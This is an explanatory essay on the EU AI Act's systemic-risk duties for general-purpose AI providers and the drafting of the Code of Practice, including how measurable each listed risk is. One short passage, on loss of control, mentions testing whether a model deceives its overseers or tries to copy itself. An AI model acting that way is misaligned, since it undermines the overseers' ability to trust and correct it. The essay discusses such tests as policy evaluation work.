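# Broad lists of AI risks in regulation: whether they can be measured and enforced

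## What the EU rules ask of developers, and what "risk-based" means

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence and entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on "providers", its word for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which range from help with a cyberattack to harm to "society as a whole".

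Help with a cyberattack looks testable. An evaluator can give a model some software with a known flaw, ask it to find and exploit the flaw, and count how often it succeeds. The evaluator can then repeat the exercise with an older model, or with a person who has no model at all, and compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page, part of an online copy of the Act with its explanatory paragraphs, even gives the stages at which a model might help: finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, and using them in an operation. (Such a test measures what a model can do. It gives no direct estimate of how many attackers will use the model, or how much damage they will cause.)

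Nobody can run a comparable exercise for "society as a whole", because the phrase doesn't specify a group of people, a condition that might get worse or a period to study. If public trust changed, for example, the change would have many causes besides one model. Critics call such entries "nebulous risks", meaning listed harms that lack an agreed definition, indicator or threshold. This isn't a legal term, so a provider gains no exemption by showing that a listed harm fits it.

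### From the definition of risk to the duty to assess it

Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The Act doesn't specify how to combine them. The obvious method is multiplication, which makes a 1-in-10,000 chance of €10 billion in damage equal to a 1-in-10 chance of €10 million, since the expected loss is €1 million in both cases. The definition also allows a regulator who worries mostly about catastrophes to rank the first risk far higher. Multiplication requires a unit for severity as well. Money or deaths would work for some harms, but it is much less clear what unit would work for damage to democracy.

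Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which is easier to follow in pieces:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) explains that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that this is no fixed level and will move as models improve.
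- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The Act attaches no figure to "significant".
- That impact must come from the models' reach, or from harm that has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable". The harm may be to fundamental rights, to people's health or safety, to public security, or to society as a whole. A provider therefore cannot wait for the harm to happen before looking at it. The "or" also suggests that very wide use could supply the impact by itself.
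- The risk must be one that can spread "at scale across the value chain", the chain that leads from the model to the products that other companies build on it and to the people who use them.

The capability requirement is in tension with the mention of society as a whole. Many social harms seem to depend less on how capable a model is than on how many people use it, and a mediocre but popular model could probably cause a good share of them. These harms are excluded if "specific to" is a strict condition, but covered if reach matters more, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer. Recital 110 does little to narrow the definition, since its examples of systemic risk "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, effects on democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. This makes it an open-ended risk list, meaning a list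 of broad harms that a developer must consider, with no fixed indicator or threshold for each.

Under Article 51, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to compare directly, the article presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token of text, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses that line after about 17 trillion tokens. In early 2025 the Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and wrote that "a handful of companies" developed models in the class. The 10^25 threshold was still in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, on the Commission's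 *Article 51* page.

A provider can contest the presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the leaders, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because in its view the risks still exist and need assessment. The 10^25 threshold is therefore a rough marker of capability. It does not measure how likely or severe any particular harm is, yet it is the only numerical threshold for risk in these articles.

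Once a model is in the class, its developer must meet the duties in Article 55, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The duty to assess and mitigate is broad, covering "possible systemic risks at Union level" whether they come from the model's development, release or use, and the article doesn't say how small a risk must be to be acceptable. The duty to evaluate refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but such protocols may not exist for many harms. The European Commission expects that outside evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent.

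Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, encourages and helps with their drafting. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page, a code should cover the type and nature of the systemic risks, as well as measures for assessing and managing them. Those measures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. In practice, the drafters of the first code therefore had to turn the broad concept in Article 3(65) into steps, indicators and thresholds that two assessors would apply in the same way.

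### The Code of Practice and its legal effect

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) appeared in July 2025 and has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the transparency and copyright chapters address all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that make the most advanced ones.

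Nine independent experts, three chairs and six vice-chairs, led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter over nine months, with several rounds of comment from providers, civil society and other experts. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, such as the makers of OpenAI o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then leading models. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, since some estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The number of providers matters for any long list of risks because a very large company can staff an open-ended assessment that may be out of proportion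 for a small one.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes managing systemic risk as a cycle. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its standing document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risks. Before it places a model on the market, it identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the cycle again. It reports to the AI Office on what it has done. Signatories must always assess four specified systemic risks and must also consider a wider set of harms.

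Signing the Code is voluntary and does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", though summaries often say it does. Under such a presumption, the law treats a company as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Article 55(2) grants it to providers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request, and only for the duties that the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker benefit. Samwald and colleagues list guiding providers in demonstrating compliance among the Code's objectives, while recognising that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. In July 2026 the European Union confirmed that codes give no such presumption in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Under its recital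 41, codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The same package removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The opinion is about the Code itself, and a signatory can still carry out its commitments badly.

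The benefits of signing the Code are mostly practical. The European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that they do a gap analysis against the Code, and tells them to expect more requests for information.

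Adherence to the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so Article 3(65) still applies to signatories, including the words "society as a whole". If adherence were conclusive, the Code's list would in effect be a signatory's whole duty, and any harm the drafters left out would no longer matter for that company. A shorter list in the Code would make a signatory's everyday work more definite, but only an amendment to the Act could remove the broad categories from the law.

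### Two senses of "risk-based"

In one sense of "risk-based", duties grow with the level of risk. The European Commission (2025) uses the term this way when it describes the Act as rules "based on the level of risk" that AI systems can pose. The Act prohibits some practices, regulates high-risk systems heavily and regulates most others much more lightly. The extra duties for the systemic-risk class work the same way. A regulator can run such a scheme without estimating any particular harm. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations comes under Article 55 even if no one has estimated how likely it is to cause harm.

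In the other sense, a duty is risk-based if it depends on an estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is. Article 3(2) uses this sense, and so does Article 56, which requires a code's measures to take severity and probability into account. A scheme can be risk-based in the first sense but not the second if it puts the right companies in the top class and then gives them a list of harms that none of them can estimate.

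Each side in the dispute over broad lists can therefore call its position risk-based. Critics can argue that a duty to assess harm to society as a whole is not risk-based, since nobody can even roughly estimate the probability or severity of that harm, and that effort should go to harms for which someone can. Defenders can answer that the most capable models warrant the widest scrutiny, and that a list limited to what is easy to measure would reflect how measurable the risks are rather than how large they are. The Code offers defenders some support, as Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle there for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available scientific data.

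On the text alone, the critics' argument seems to go too far. Article 56 requires measures to "take into consideration" severity and probability, and a reasoned judgement in words could satisfy that. But the defenders still need some kind of estimate. Samwald and colleagues say signatories should interpret the Code's appendix of risks, where its meaning is unclear, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk.

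### Four tests for a listed harm

Whether a company can carry out such an estimate, and a regulator check it, depends on the particular harm. Four questions help to tell whether anyone has operationalised it:

- Definition: would two assessors, working separately, agree on which events count as the harm?
- Indicator: is there something they can observe or count that rises and falls with it?
- Threshold: is there a level of that indicator at which the provider must do something?
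- Attribution: can they tell how much of the harm comes from the model, and how much from other tools, other models or people acting without AI?

The European Commission has already devised a rough test for another vague phrase in the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which gives a company nothing specific to check. The Commission decided that it could not feasibly list all the capabilities that would qualify, so it chose training compute as the main indicator. It set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. It concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose. The test is crude, but two companies with the same model should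 usually reach the same answer. This problem was also easier to solve because compute is a property of the model, so the question of attribution hardly comes up.

Help with a cyberattack does fairly well on these tests. Recital 110 partly defines it, the success rate on hacking tasks is a usable indicator, and a comparison with attackers who lack the model helps somewhat with attribution. The law sets no threshold, so someone else has to. Harm to society as a whole is not defined well enough to answer the other three questions. A narrower harm within it may do better. For example, an evaluator could count how often a model gives false answers about when and where to vote, though linking those answers to votes that people failed to cast would be much harder.

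Attribution also matters legally, because Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider that cannot separate its model's effect on an election or public trust from other influences will struggle to show whether the risk is systemic under the Act, and the AI Office will struggle to show that the provider got it wrong.

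## Deciding which risks to list: the drafting dispute of 2024 and 2025

The dispute over the Code was about which harms to name and what a company had to do about the rest. When the Code's drafters started work in October 2024, they could have copied the examples in Recital 110 and left providers to work out what each one meant, or listed only the harms that someone already knew how to test for. Over the following nine months, they settled on an approach between these two.

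Naming a harm matters because companies tend to focus on the harms that are listed. The drafters said the list in the first draft was not exhaustive, but CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the civil society group Center for Democracy and Technology, expected providers to put the named risks first anyway. The list could also matter outside the EU. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that the Safety and Security chapter might point to the norms that shape global expectations of frontier developers.

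### Three drafts and a final text

The independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote three public drafts before the final Code. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out in November 2024 with six systemic risks:

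- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of control over powerful autonomous models
- automated use of models for AI research and development
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Some of these entries were very broad. Persuasion and manipulation covered election interference, but also loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Signatories "may identify further systemic risks" beyond these six, and the examples ranged from major accidents and mass surveillance to economic stability, human agency and society as a whole. The word "may" made this optional, so a company that considered only the six would have complied with the text.

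The drafters published the list before they had a rule for what belonged on it. Under the list, they asked what criteria should make a risk systemic, which risks they should add first, and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which followed on 19 December, included a rule for deciding which risks to list. The rule drew on the wording of Article 3(65) and some features of the harm itself, such as how fast it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. It also included three practical criteria. First, the risk should be recognised in major international frameworks. Second, methods for assessing it should exist or be reasonable to develop, and a model provider should be able to apply them meaningfully. Third, existing work should already have shown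 that at least parts of the risk can be assessed.

This produced a list of five risks. Automated AI research became part of "loss of human oversight", the new name for loss of control. The manipulation entry no longer included the phrases about media trust and oversimplified knowledge. Discrimination stayed, with a note that it did not cover intentional misuse. Signatories would now "commit to considering" further harms, including privacy infringements, sexual abuse imagery and effects on democratic processes. In a box, the AI Office warned that parts of the list might eventually fit better in official guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign.

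The biggest change came on 11 March 2025 with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The draft kept four "selected" risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It moved discrimination to a separate appendix, "Other types of risks for potential consideration", which also listed privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. It rewrote the description of manipulation to focus on the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, especially over several turns of conversation, and removed election interference.

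The second appendix could be read as optional or binding, although many people described it as optional. Under Measure II.3.1 of the third draft, signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk that they can reasonably foresee, as long as it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. A company that foresaw such a risk and ignored it would have broken the commitment. But the drafters' explanatory note on the appendix refers to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", and the title refers to "potential" consideration. In practice, the company itself would have first judged what was foreseeable, and it had little reason to look hard for such risks.

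The final Code of July 2025 kept the four risks mandatory and strengthened the duty to search for others. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, signatories must compile a list of possible risks from broad types that include public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. These types are now listed in Appendix 1.1, which in March had listed the four selected risks. Signatories still decide which of the harms they find are systemic, using a procedure set out in the Code.

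| Harm | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (Mar 2025) | Final Code (Jul 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation and media trust | Listed, with election interference | Listed, as distortion of behaviour | Mandatory |
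| Illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed, without intentional misuse | Moved to "other types" | Part of the search, under fundamental rights |
| Other harms to rights and society | Signatories may add them | Signatories must consider them | Signatories must select them if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Signatories must search for them |

### The case for a short list

In November 2024 Miles Brundage and Dean Ball, in *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, told the drafters that "less is more" when defining systemic risks. Brundage had been head of policy research at OpenAI, and Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank in the United States. They thought that the first draft would spread the attention of companies and regulators too thin, and that it gave no detail on how to measure any of the risks. The missing detail did little harm for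 hacking and CBRN weapons, since the major Western developers already ran such tests under earlier voluntary commitments. But they couldn't see how a company or regulator would begin to measure risks to "society as a whole" or "human agency".

They also argue that some harms only become visible after a model has been in use for a while, so a developer has to treat its unreleased model as if it might cause them. The first draft said there was less need for comprehensive measures when a new model had the same capabilities as models already in safe use. If one company took expensive precautions and released its model without incident, a second company could release a similar model some months later with fewer precautions, even though the first model may have been safe only because of the precautions taken.

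Brundage and Ball proposed to avoid this by restricting the list in four ways:

- A developer must be able to observe the risk reasonably well before release, from characteristics of the model.
- Companies should measure it with objective criteria, meaning formal evaluations.
- The measurement should concern marginal risk, the risk that the new model adds to what available models already make possible.
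- Anyone who wants to add a risk later must show that it meets these criteria and is "truly extreme", for example equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage.

They believed that five risks could be measured before release: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, autonomous AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. They accepted five of the first draft's six entries and removed discrimination and the open invitation, a much smaller cut than "less is more" suggests. They also kept persuasion and loss of control, which other critics thought were among the vaguest entries.

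Brundage and Ball's first criterion doesn't obviously exclude discrimination. An evaluator can give an unreleased model the same job application under two different names, repeat this a few thousand times, and compare the scores. The result would not show how many people will lose a job because of the model. But a persuasion test has the same limitation, since it can show that a model changes people's minds in an experiment without showing what will happen in an election. Brundage and Ball don't explain why persuasion meets the criterion and discrimination doesn't. They mention that all five of their risks appear, directly or indirectly, in existing voluntary commitments, and this may have influenced their selection more than observability did.

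The $10 billion threshold is also lower than it looks for a harm that affects nearly everyone. The EU has about 450 million residents, so a loss of roughly $22 each would meet it. The threshold is hard to use for harms to rights or democracy because they are hard to convert into money. Its proponents applied it only to additions and did not try to show that their own five risks would meet it.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single comparison but a weaker one over a series of releases. For example, a rule might count a model as risky if it raises the success rate on some dangerous task by 10 percentage points over the best available model. Five successive releases that each add 3 points would raise the rate by 15 points without triggering the rule. Brundage and Ball saw a related difficulty with AI research. They expected that progress towards fully automating it might be gradual,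 and they wanted the Code to emphasise the capability that each new model adds.

The marginal test may also bring back the timing problem. If "available models" means available capabilities, the second company's similar model adds nothing and is again exempt from the precautions. If the baseline instead includes the first model's safeguards, the second company has to match them, which is better. They wrote that the baseline needed further specification, and this choice seems to matter most.

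In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage estimated that a large company with reasonable safety work already in place would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to comply. He made an exception for a proposed indicator on engineering hours, which he thought would require nearly doubling the engineering staff or sharply cutting other work. So the largest companies could probably afford to comply with a broad list. But Brundage still worried that badly aimed requirements would distract people from more pressing risks and give safety a bad name inside companies.

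He also objected to the note that excluded intentional misuse from the discrimination entry, so although he advocated the short list, he wanted this entry to be wider. He argued that large-scale illegal discrimination would already violate any platform's terms of use, and that the draft elsewhere called for companies to have safeguards against misuse.

Google supported a different limit. A two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, written in response to the second draft, asked for a list of risks that companies can "effectively" mitigate "at the model level", to avoid confusion along the value chain. The document names no author, but an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), shows that Google Germany filed it after sending it to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025.

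This test is stricter than it sounds, because a company may be able to measure a risk without being able to do much about it. In the second draft, the drafters had accepted that providers might only be able to assess some risks. For example, a model provider can measure whether its model ranks equally qualified job candidates differently by sex, but the employer chooses the job criteria and decides who gets an interview. Google's criterion would probably take this risk off the provider's list, and the employer would then lose information from the company that had tested the model most thoroughly.

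### The case for harms to rights

CDT Europe thought the drafters of the same six risks had their priorities "backwards". The drafters put cyber offence and CBRN at the top, although CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added significant risk there compared with existing technology. It described loss of control and loss of trust in the media as "quite fuzzily conceptualised". Discrimination came last, in a narrow form, despite a large body of research on bias in general-purpose models. The list left out privacy and sexual abuse imagery.

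CDT Europe asked the drafters to make several changes:

- Remove the word "large-scale" from discrimination, since it might lead companies to neglect small minorities, whom the right exists to protect.
- Remove "illegal" as well, because it is unclear how discrimination law applies to these models.
- Add child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance.
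- Order the list from the least to the most speculative risk, or state that the order means nothing.

CDT Europe wanted a list sorted by evidence, not simply a longer one, and it was as worried as Brundage and Ball about companies using limited resources on the wrong thing. It also objected to vague entries, because every political campaign tries to persuade people and what counts as disinformation often depends on one's politics. A company that must reduce such a badly defined risk may do so by blocking legitimate speech. CDT Europe's concern was therefore that vagueness would make companies comply too eagerly, whereas industry complained that companies couldn't comply at all.

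Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models and datasets, assessed each entry on the list in a December 2024 post, *EU AI Act*. It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It considered CBRN risks remote, and manipulation too dependent on context to evaluate at the level of the model. The company saw automated AI research as something that could make other risks worse rather than a risk in itself. It objected less to cyber offence and discrimination, but doubted that either related clearly to measurable characteristics of a model outside a particular use.

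Hugging Face was more worried about accidental harm from careless deployment. Its examples were faulty AI-generated code that causes a global outage like the one that followed the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, and an AI system that misjudges people's entitlement to unemployment benefits. It noted that Recital 110 mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, neither of which was among the six. Both of Hugging Face's examples involve models that their sellers present as highly capable, so they arguably meet the Act's capability requirement.

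The company also had a theory about how the list came about. Several large developers had published safety frameworks on the very topics that the drafters chose, and Hugging Face thought it reasonable to assume that those developers would be most willing to keep working on them. It wanted independent researchers to define and study the risks, with developers supplying information. Brundage and Ball had cited much the same fact, the overlap with existing voluntary commitments, in favour of their five risks, because it meant a growing body of practice and a manageable burden. Both readings are plausible. Established practice makes a duty easier to carry out and to check, but it also lets the companies under regulation influence what the regulator asks about. (Hugging Face has an interest here too, since it speaks for smaller and open-source developers, who would find it hard to build CBRN evaluations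 of their own.)

The third draft turned this technical disagreement into a political one. A week after it appeared, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that Recital 110 explicitly mentions bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, but the draft included none of these among its selected risks. In the same month, eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had negotiated for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council.

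The negotiators complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become entirely voluntary, which they said they had never agreed to. Their legal argument has three steps. First, Article 3(65) lists effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside effects on health and security, without ranking them. Second, the test of high-impact capabilities determines which models fall under the strict rules, and the drafters had wrongly reused it to decide which harms a company must assess once its model is covered. Third, a code of practice cannot rewrite essential parts of a law, because EU case law reserves those for the legislature.

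The signatories overstated their first complaint, because Measure II.3.1 uses the word "shall". Their second step is also doubtful, because Article 3(65) itself requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the drafters did not import that condition from the rules on classification. A court would start from the words of the Act, whatever some of its negotiators said about them a year later. Still, the signatories were right that the drafters had separated harms that the definition lists together. Their letter also had obvious political weight, because they had steered the law through Parliament and Council. They asked the Commission to reject any Code that left rights out.

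### What counts as evidence

Critics on both sides objected in almost the same words to the risks that concerned the other side. Brundage and Ball could not see how anyone would assess harm to society as a whole, and Hugging Face and CDT Europe said much the same about loss of control. All of them wanted the list to rest on evidence, but between them they used at least three different standards for what that meant.

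One standard for listing a risk is whether similar harm has already happened to people. CDT Europe leaned towards this standard when it asked for "actual risks being posed here and now" to come before speculative ones. It works well for sexual abuse imagery, since investigators and child protection groups had documented real cases, but poorly for catastrophes, because the drafters could add such a risk only after the catastrophe had happened, and the Act also covers foreseeable harm.

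Another is tested capability, which Brundage and Ball wanted. Evaluators can apply it before release and compare their results. It favours harms that one user can cause with one model, such as writing an exploit, over harms that build up across millions of ordinary uses.

The last is plausible severity, where the outcome would be so bad that even a small chance justifies attention. This is the main reason for listing loss of control, and it also supports listing CBRN risks. The drafters accepted some of this reasoning when they wrote the precautionary principle into the second draft. CDT Europe objected that such rankings rest on uncertain predictions about how large a catastrophe might be. That is a fair criticism of any precise ranking, but it doesn't show that the probability is low enough to ignore.

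None of the critics applied the same standard to every risk. CDT Europe presented discrimination as a harm supported by evidence, but most of the studies it cited test how models judge speakers of different dialects, whether they repeat false beliefs about race in medicine, or how they treat job applicants. These tests provide evidence of what models tend to do, as a developer's cyber evaluation does. For CBRN and cyber offence, however, CDT Europe asked for proof of significant added risk compared with existing technology. Meeting that standard for discrimination would have required showing that models make worse hiring or medical decisions than the people and software they replace. That may well be true, but tests of the model alone can't establish it.

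Brundage and Ball had a similar problem with loss of control, which they put among the risks that a developer can measure before release. A developer can test for some behaviors that could contribute to it, such as whether a model deceives its overseers or tries to copy itself. But using those results to estimate the probability that people lose control of a model requires many assumptions, and it is not clear that it requires fewer than predicting widespread discrimination from biased answers.

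The age of the evidence also matters. CDT Europe and Hugging Face based their judgments of cyber and CBRN risk on the models of late 2024, and a company can't use a finding that those models added little risk to judge a much more capable successor. Bias findings can also go out of date, since later models may be more or less biased. This is a practical argument against fixing the list according to what had been demonstrated by a particular date, and the drafters seem to have accepted it.

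Applying all three standards doesn't divide the harms neatly into "safety" and "rights". Cyber offence does well on all three, since attacks happen constantly, evaluators can test for the skill, and a large attack could be very severe. Discrimination does well on tests and reasonably well on past harm, but the harm is spread over many people. The case for listing loss of control rests mostly on severity, with some support from tests. Harm to society as a whole is too undefined to meet the standards as a single entry. The drafters chose a different mandatory list from the one these results suggest, which would include cyber offence, a narrow form of discrimination and, for anyone who gives severity enough weight, loss of control.

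### The drafters' reasons

In a note attached to the third draft, the chairs and vice-chairs gave two reasons for cutting the list to four risks. First, they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, following Article 3(65). Second, they considered some of the harms they had moved to be serious but found that other laws dealt with them better. They mentioned the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act.

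The first reason fits the wording of the Act, but it doesn't separate the harms as clearly as the drafters' list implies. It applies fairly well to discrimination, because a mediocre model can be just as biased as an advanced one. It applies less well to privacy. CDT Europe cited research which found that models memorise significantly more of their training data as their capacity grows, and they can repeat any personal data they have memorised. Capacity isn't the same as high-impact capability, but the two have tended to rise together, so there is at least some case for treating leaks of personal data as a risk of the most advanced models.

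The second reason is strongest where another law reaches the company that makes the harmful decision. For instance, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to hiring software, whichever model it uses. But CDT Europe noted that the Digital Services Act deals with the platforms on which people spread intimate images without consent, while AI models often generate those images. Overlap with other law also can't have been decisive by itself, because the drafters kept harmful manipulation on the list even though they defined it partly by reference to the Commission's guidelines on practices that the AI Act already prohibits.

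Measurability seems to have influenced the duties more than the choice of risks. In the third draft, the drafters deleted the practical criteria they had introduced in December, including whether a provider can assess the risk, because such considerations might change over time and depend on the company. But they made risk tiers, the levels a provider uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, mandatory only for the four selected risks. Tiers became optional for other risks after stakeholders said that tiers might not be appropriate for them. The draft also limited the forecasting duty to when a company's models would reach dangerous capabilities, because respondents had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. A company could therefore have had to select a risk to privacy without setting a level at which that risk became unacceptable.

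Finally, the drafters wanted to keep the list open. They wrote that they did not want to lock in "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" at a time of high uncertainty, and they warned in the preamble of the third draft that a gap in the Code would not relieve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A closed list of four risks would have contradicted this, and so would a list whose open part was voluntary, which is how the negotiators had read the March text.

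The final design fits these reasons fairly well. The four mandatory risks give companies something definite to test, and the compulsory search through the broad categories addresses the complaint that a company could ignore fundamental rights altogether. But the negotiators had also argued that risks to rights and democracy needed no further narrowing once a model was in the top class. Under the final design, a signatory must look for these risks but may conclude that its model poses none that are systemic.

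Industry was not satisfied either. On the day the Code came out, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed it as simpler and closer to the Act, but said its very extensive and vaguely worded assessment duties still needed fixing. The drafters had given companies a short list of risks to start from, but had left most of the vague terms in the requirement to search for other risks.

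## Turning a broad category into an identified risk

Measure 2.1 of the final Code sets out how a signatory gets from the broad categories to particular risks. The four "specified" risks go on every signatory's list automatically. For all other harms, the signatory compiles a list of candidates, analyses the nature and sources of each one, and decides which are systemic. Measure 2.2 requires the signatory to write scenarios for every risk on the final list.

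The decision about whether a risk is systemic probably matters more than any other step for harms that are not on the mandatory list. If a company decides that a risk to privacy or public health is systemic, it has to assess that risk in much the same way as a cyber risk; otherwise, the Code requires very little more.

### Compiling the candidates

The search for risks starts from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1, which range from public health to society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues took these almost verbatim from Article 3(65), so the types add no precision to the Act. The twelve examples under them are more helpful: major accidents, critical sectors and infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, and illegal or otherwise harmful content.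 Signatories "will draw upon" these examples, so a company that never considered mental health would not have followed the process.

To make this first list, a risk only has to be one that "could" stem from the model and be systemic. The company must consider general information, such as research papers and incident databases; what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses; and relevant information from the AI Office and its panel of independent scientists. The Code's recitals add that companies should extrapolate from current adoption rates, so a harm that depends on wide use can be listed before the model has many users.

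Academic research offers many candidate risks. Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched three databases for work on large-scale harm from AI and found 1,781 documents. Three researchers screened the 1,452 that remained after duplicates were removed, checked 112 more closely and kept 86. From these they drew 13 categories of systemic risk, such as discrimination, economic disruption and warfare, and 50 sources that could contribute to them.

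The taxonomy is good evidence that researchers have discussed a harm, but not that the harm is likely, because Uuk and colleagues deliberately didn't judge plausibility. They also quote the Act's definition of "systemic risk" but use the term for large-scale societal risks in general, without checking whether each one is specific to the most advanced models. A company can therefore use the taxonomy to compile candidate risks but not to choose between them. A company that relied on it alone could also overlook risks to public mental health, because none of the 13 categories is about health.

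### Deciding which candidates are systemic

Next, the company analyses the nature of each candidate, using nine characteristics in Appendix 1.2. Three are "essential" and repeat conditions from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The other six are "contributing" characteristics:

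- The risk grows with the model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The company also looks at where the risk could come from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources and leaves room for others. Of these, 14 are capabilities (what a model can do, such as persuade people or operate autonomously) and 10 are propensities (what it tends to do, such as give biased answers or invent facts). The remaining 13 are affordances and other factors (the model's set-up and surroundings, such as its access to tools or number of users).

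This list makes it harder to dismiss a harm just because no advanced skill is obviously behind it. For example, it includes discriminatory bias, which requires no special ability. But parts of the list are circular. One of the 14 capabilities is any capability that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", and whether the model has such a capability is roughly what the company is trying to find out.

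The Code covers the final decision in a single line, which says that signatories identify the systemic risks "based on" their analysis. It gives no rule for turning that analysis into a yes or a no. The word "essential" implies that a systemic risk must have all three essential characteristics, but the contributing characteristics have no weights and no minimum number. The contributing characteristics also seem to suit attacks and accidents better than slow social harms. Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. Such risks would often be a weak match for the characteristics of speed and disproportionate harm from a few actors.

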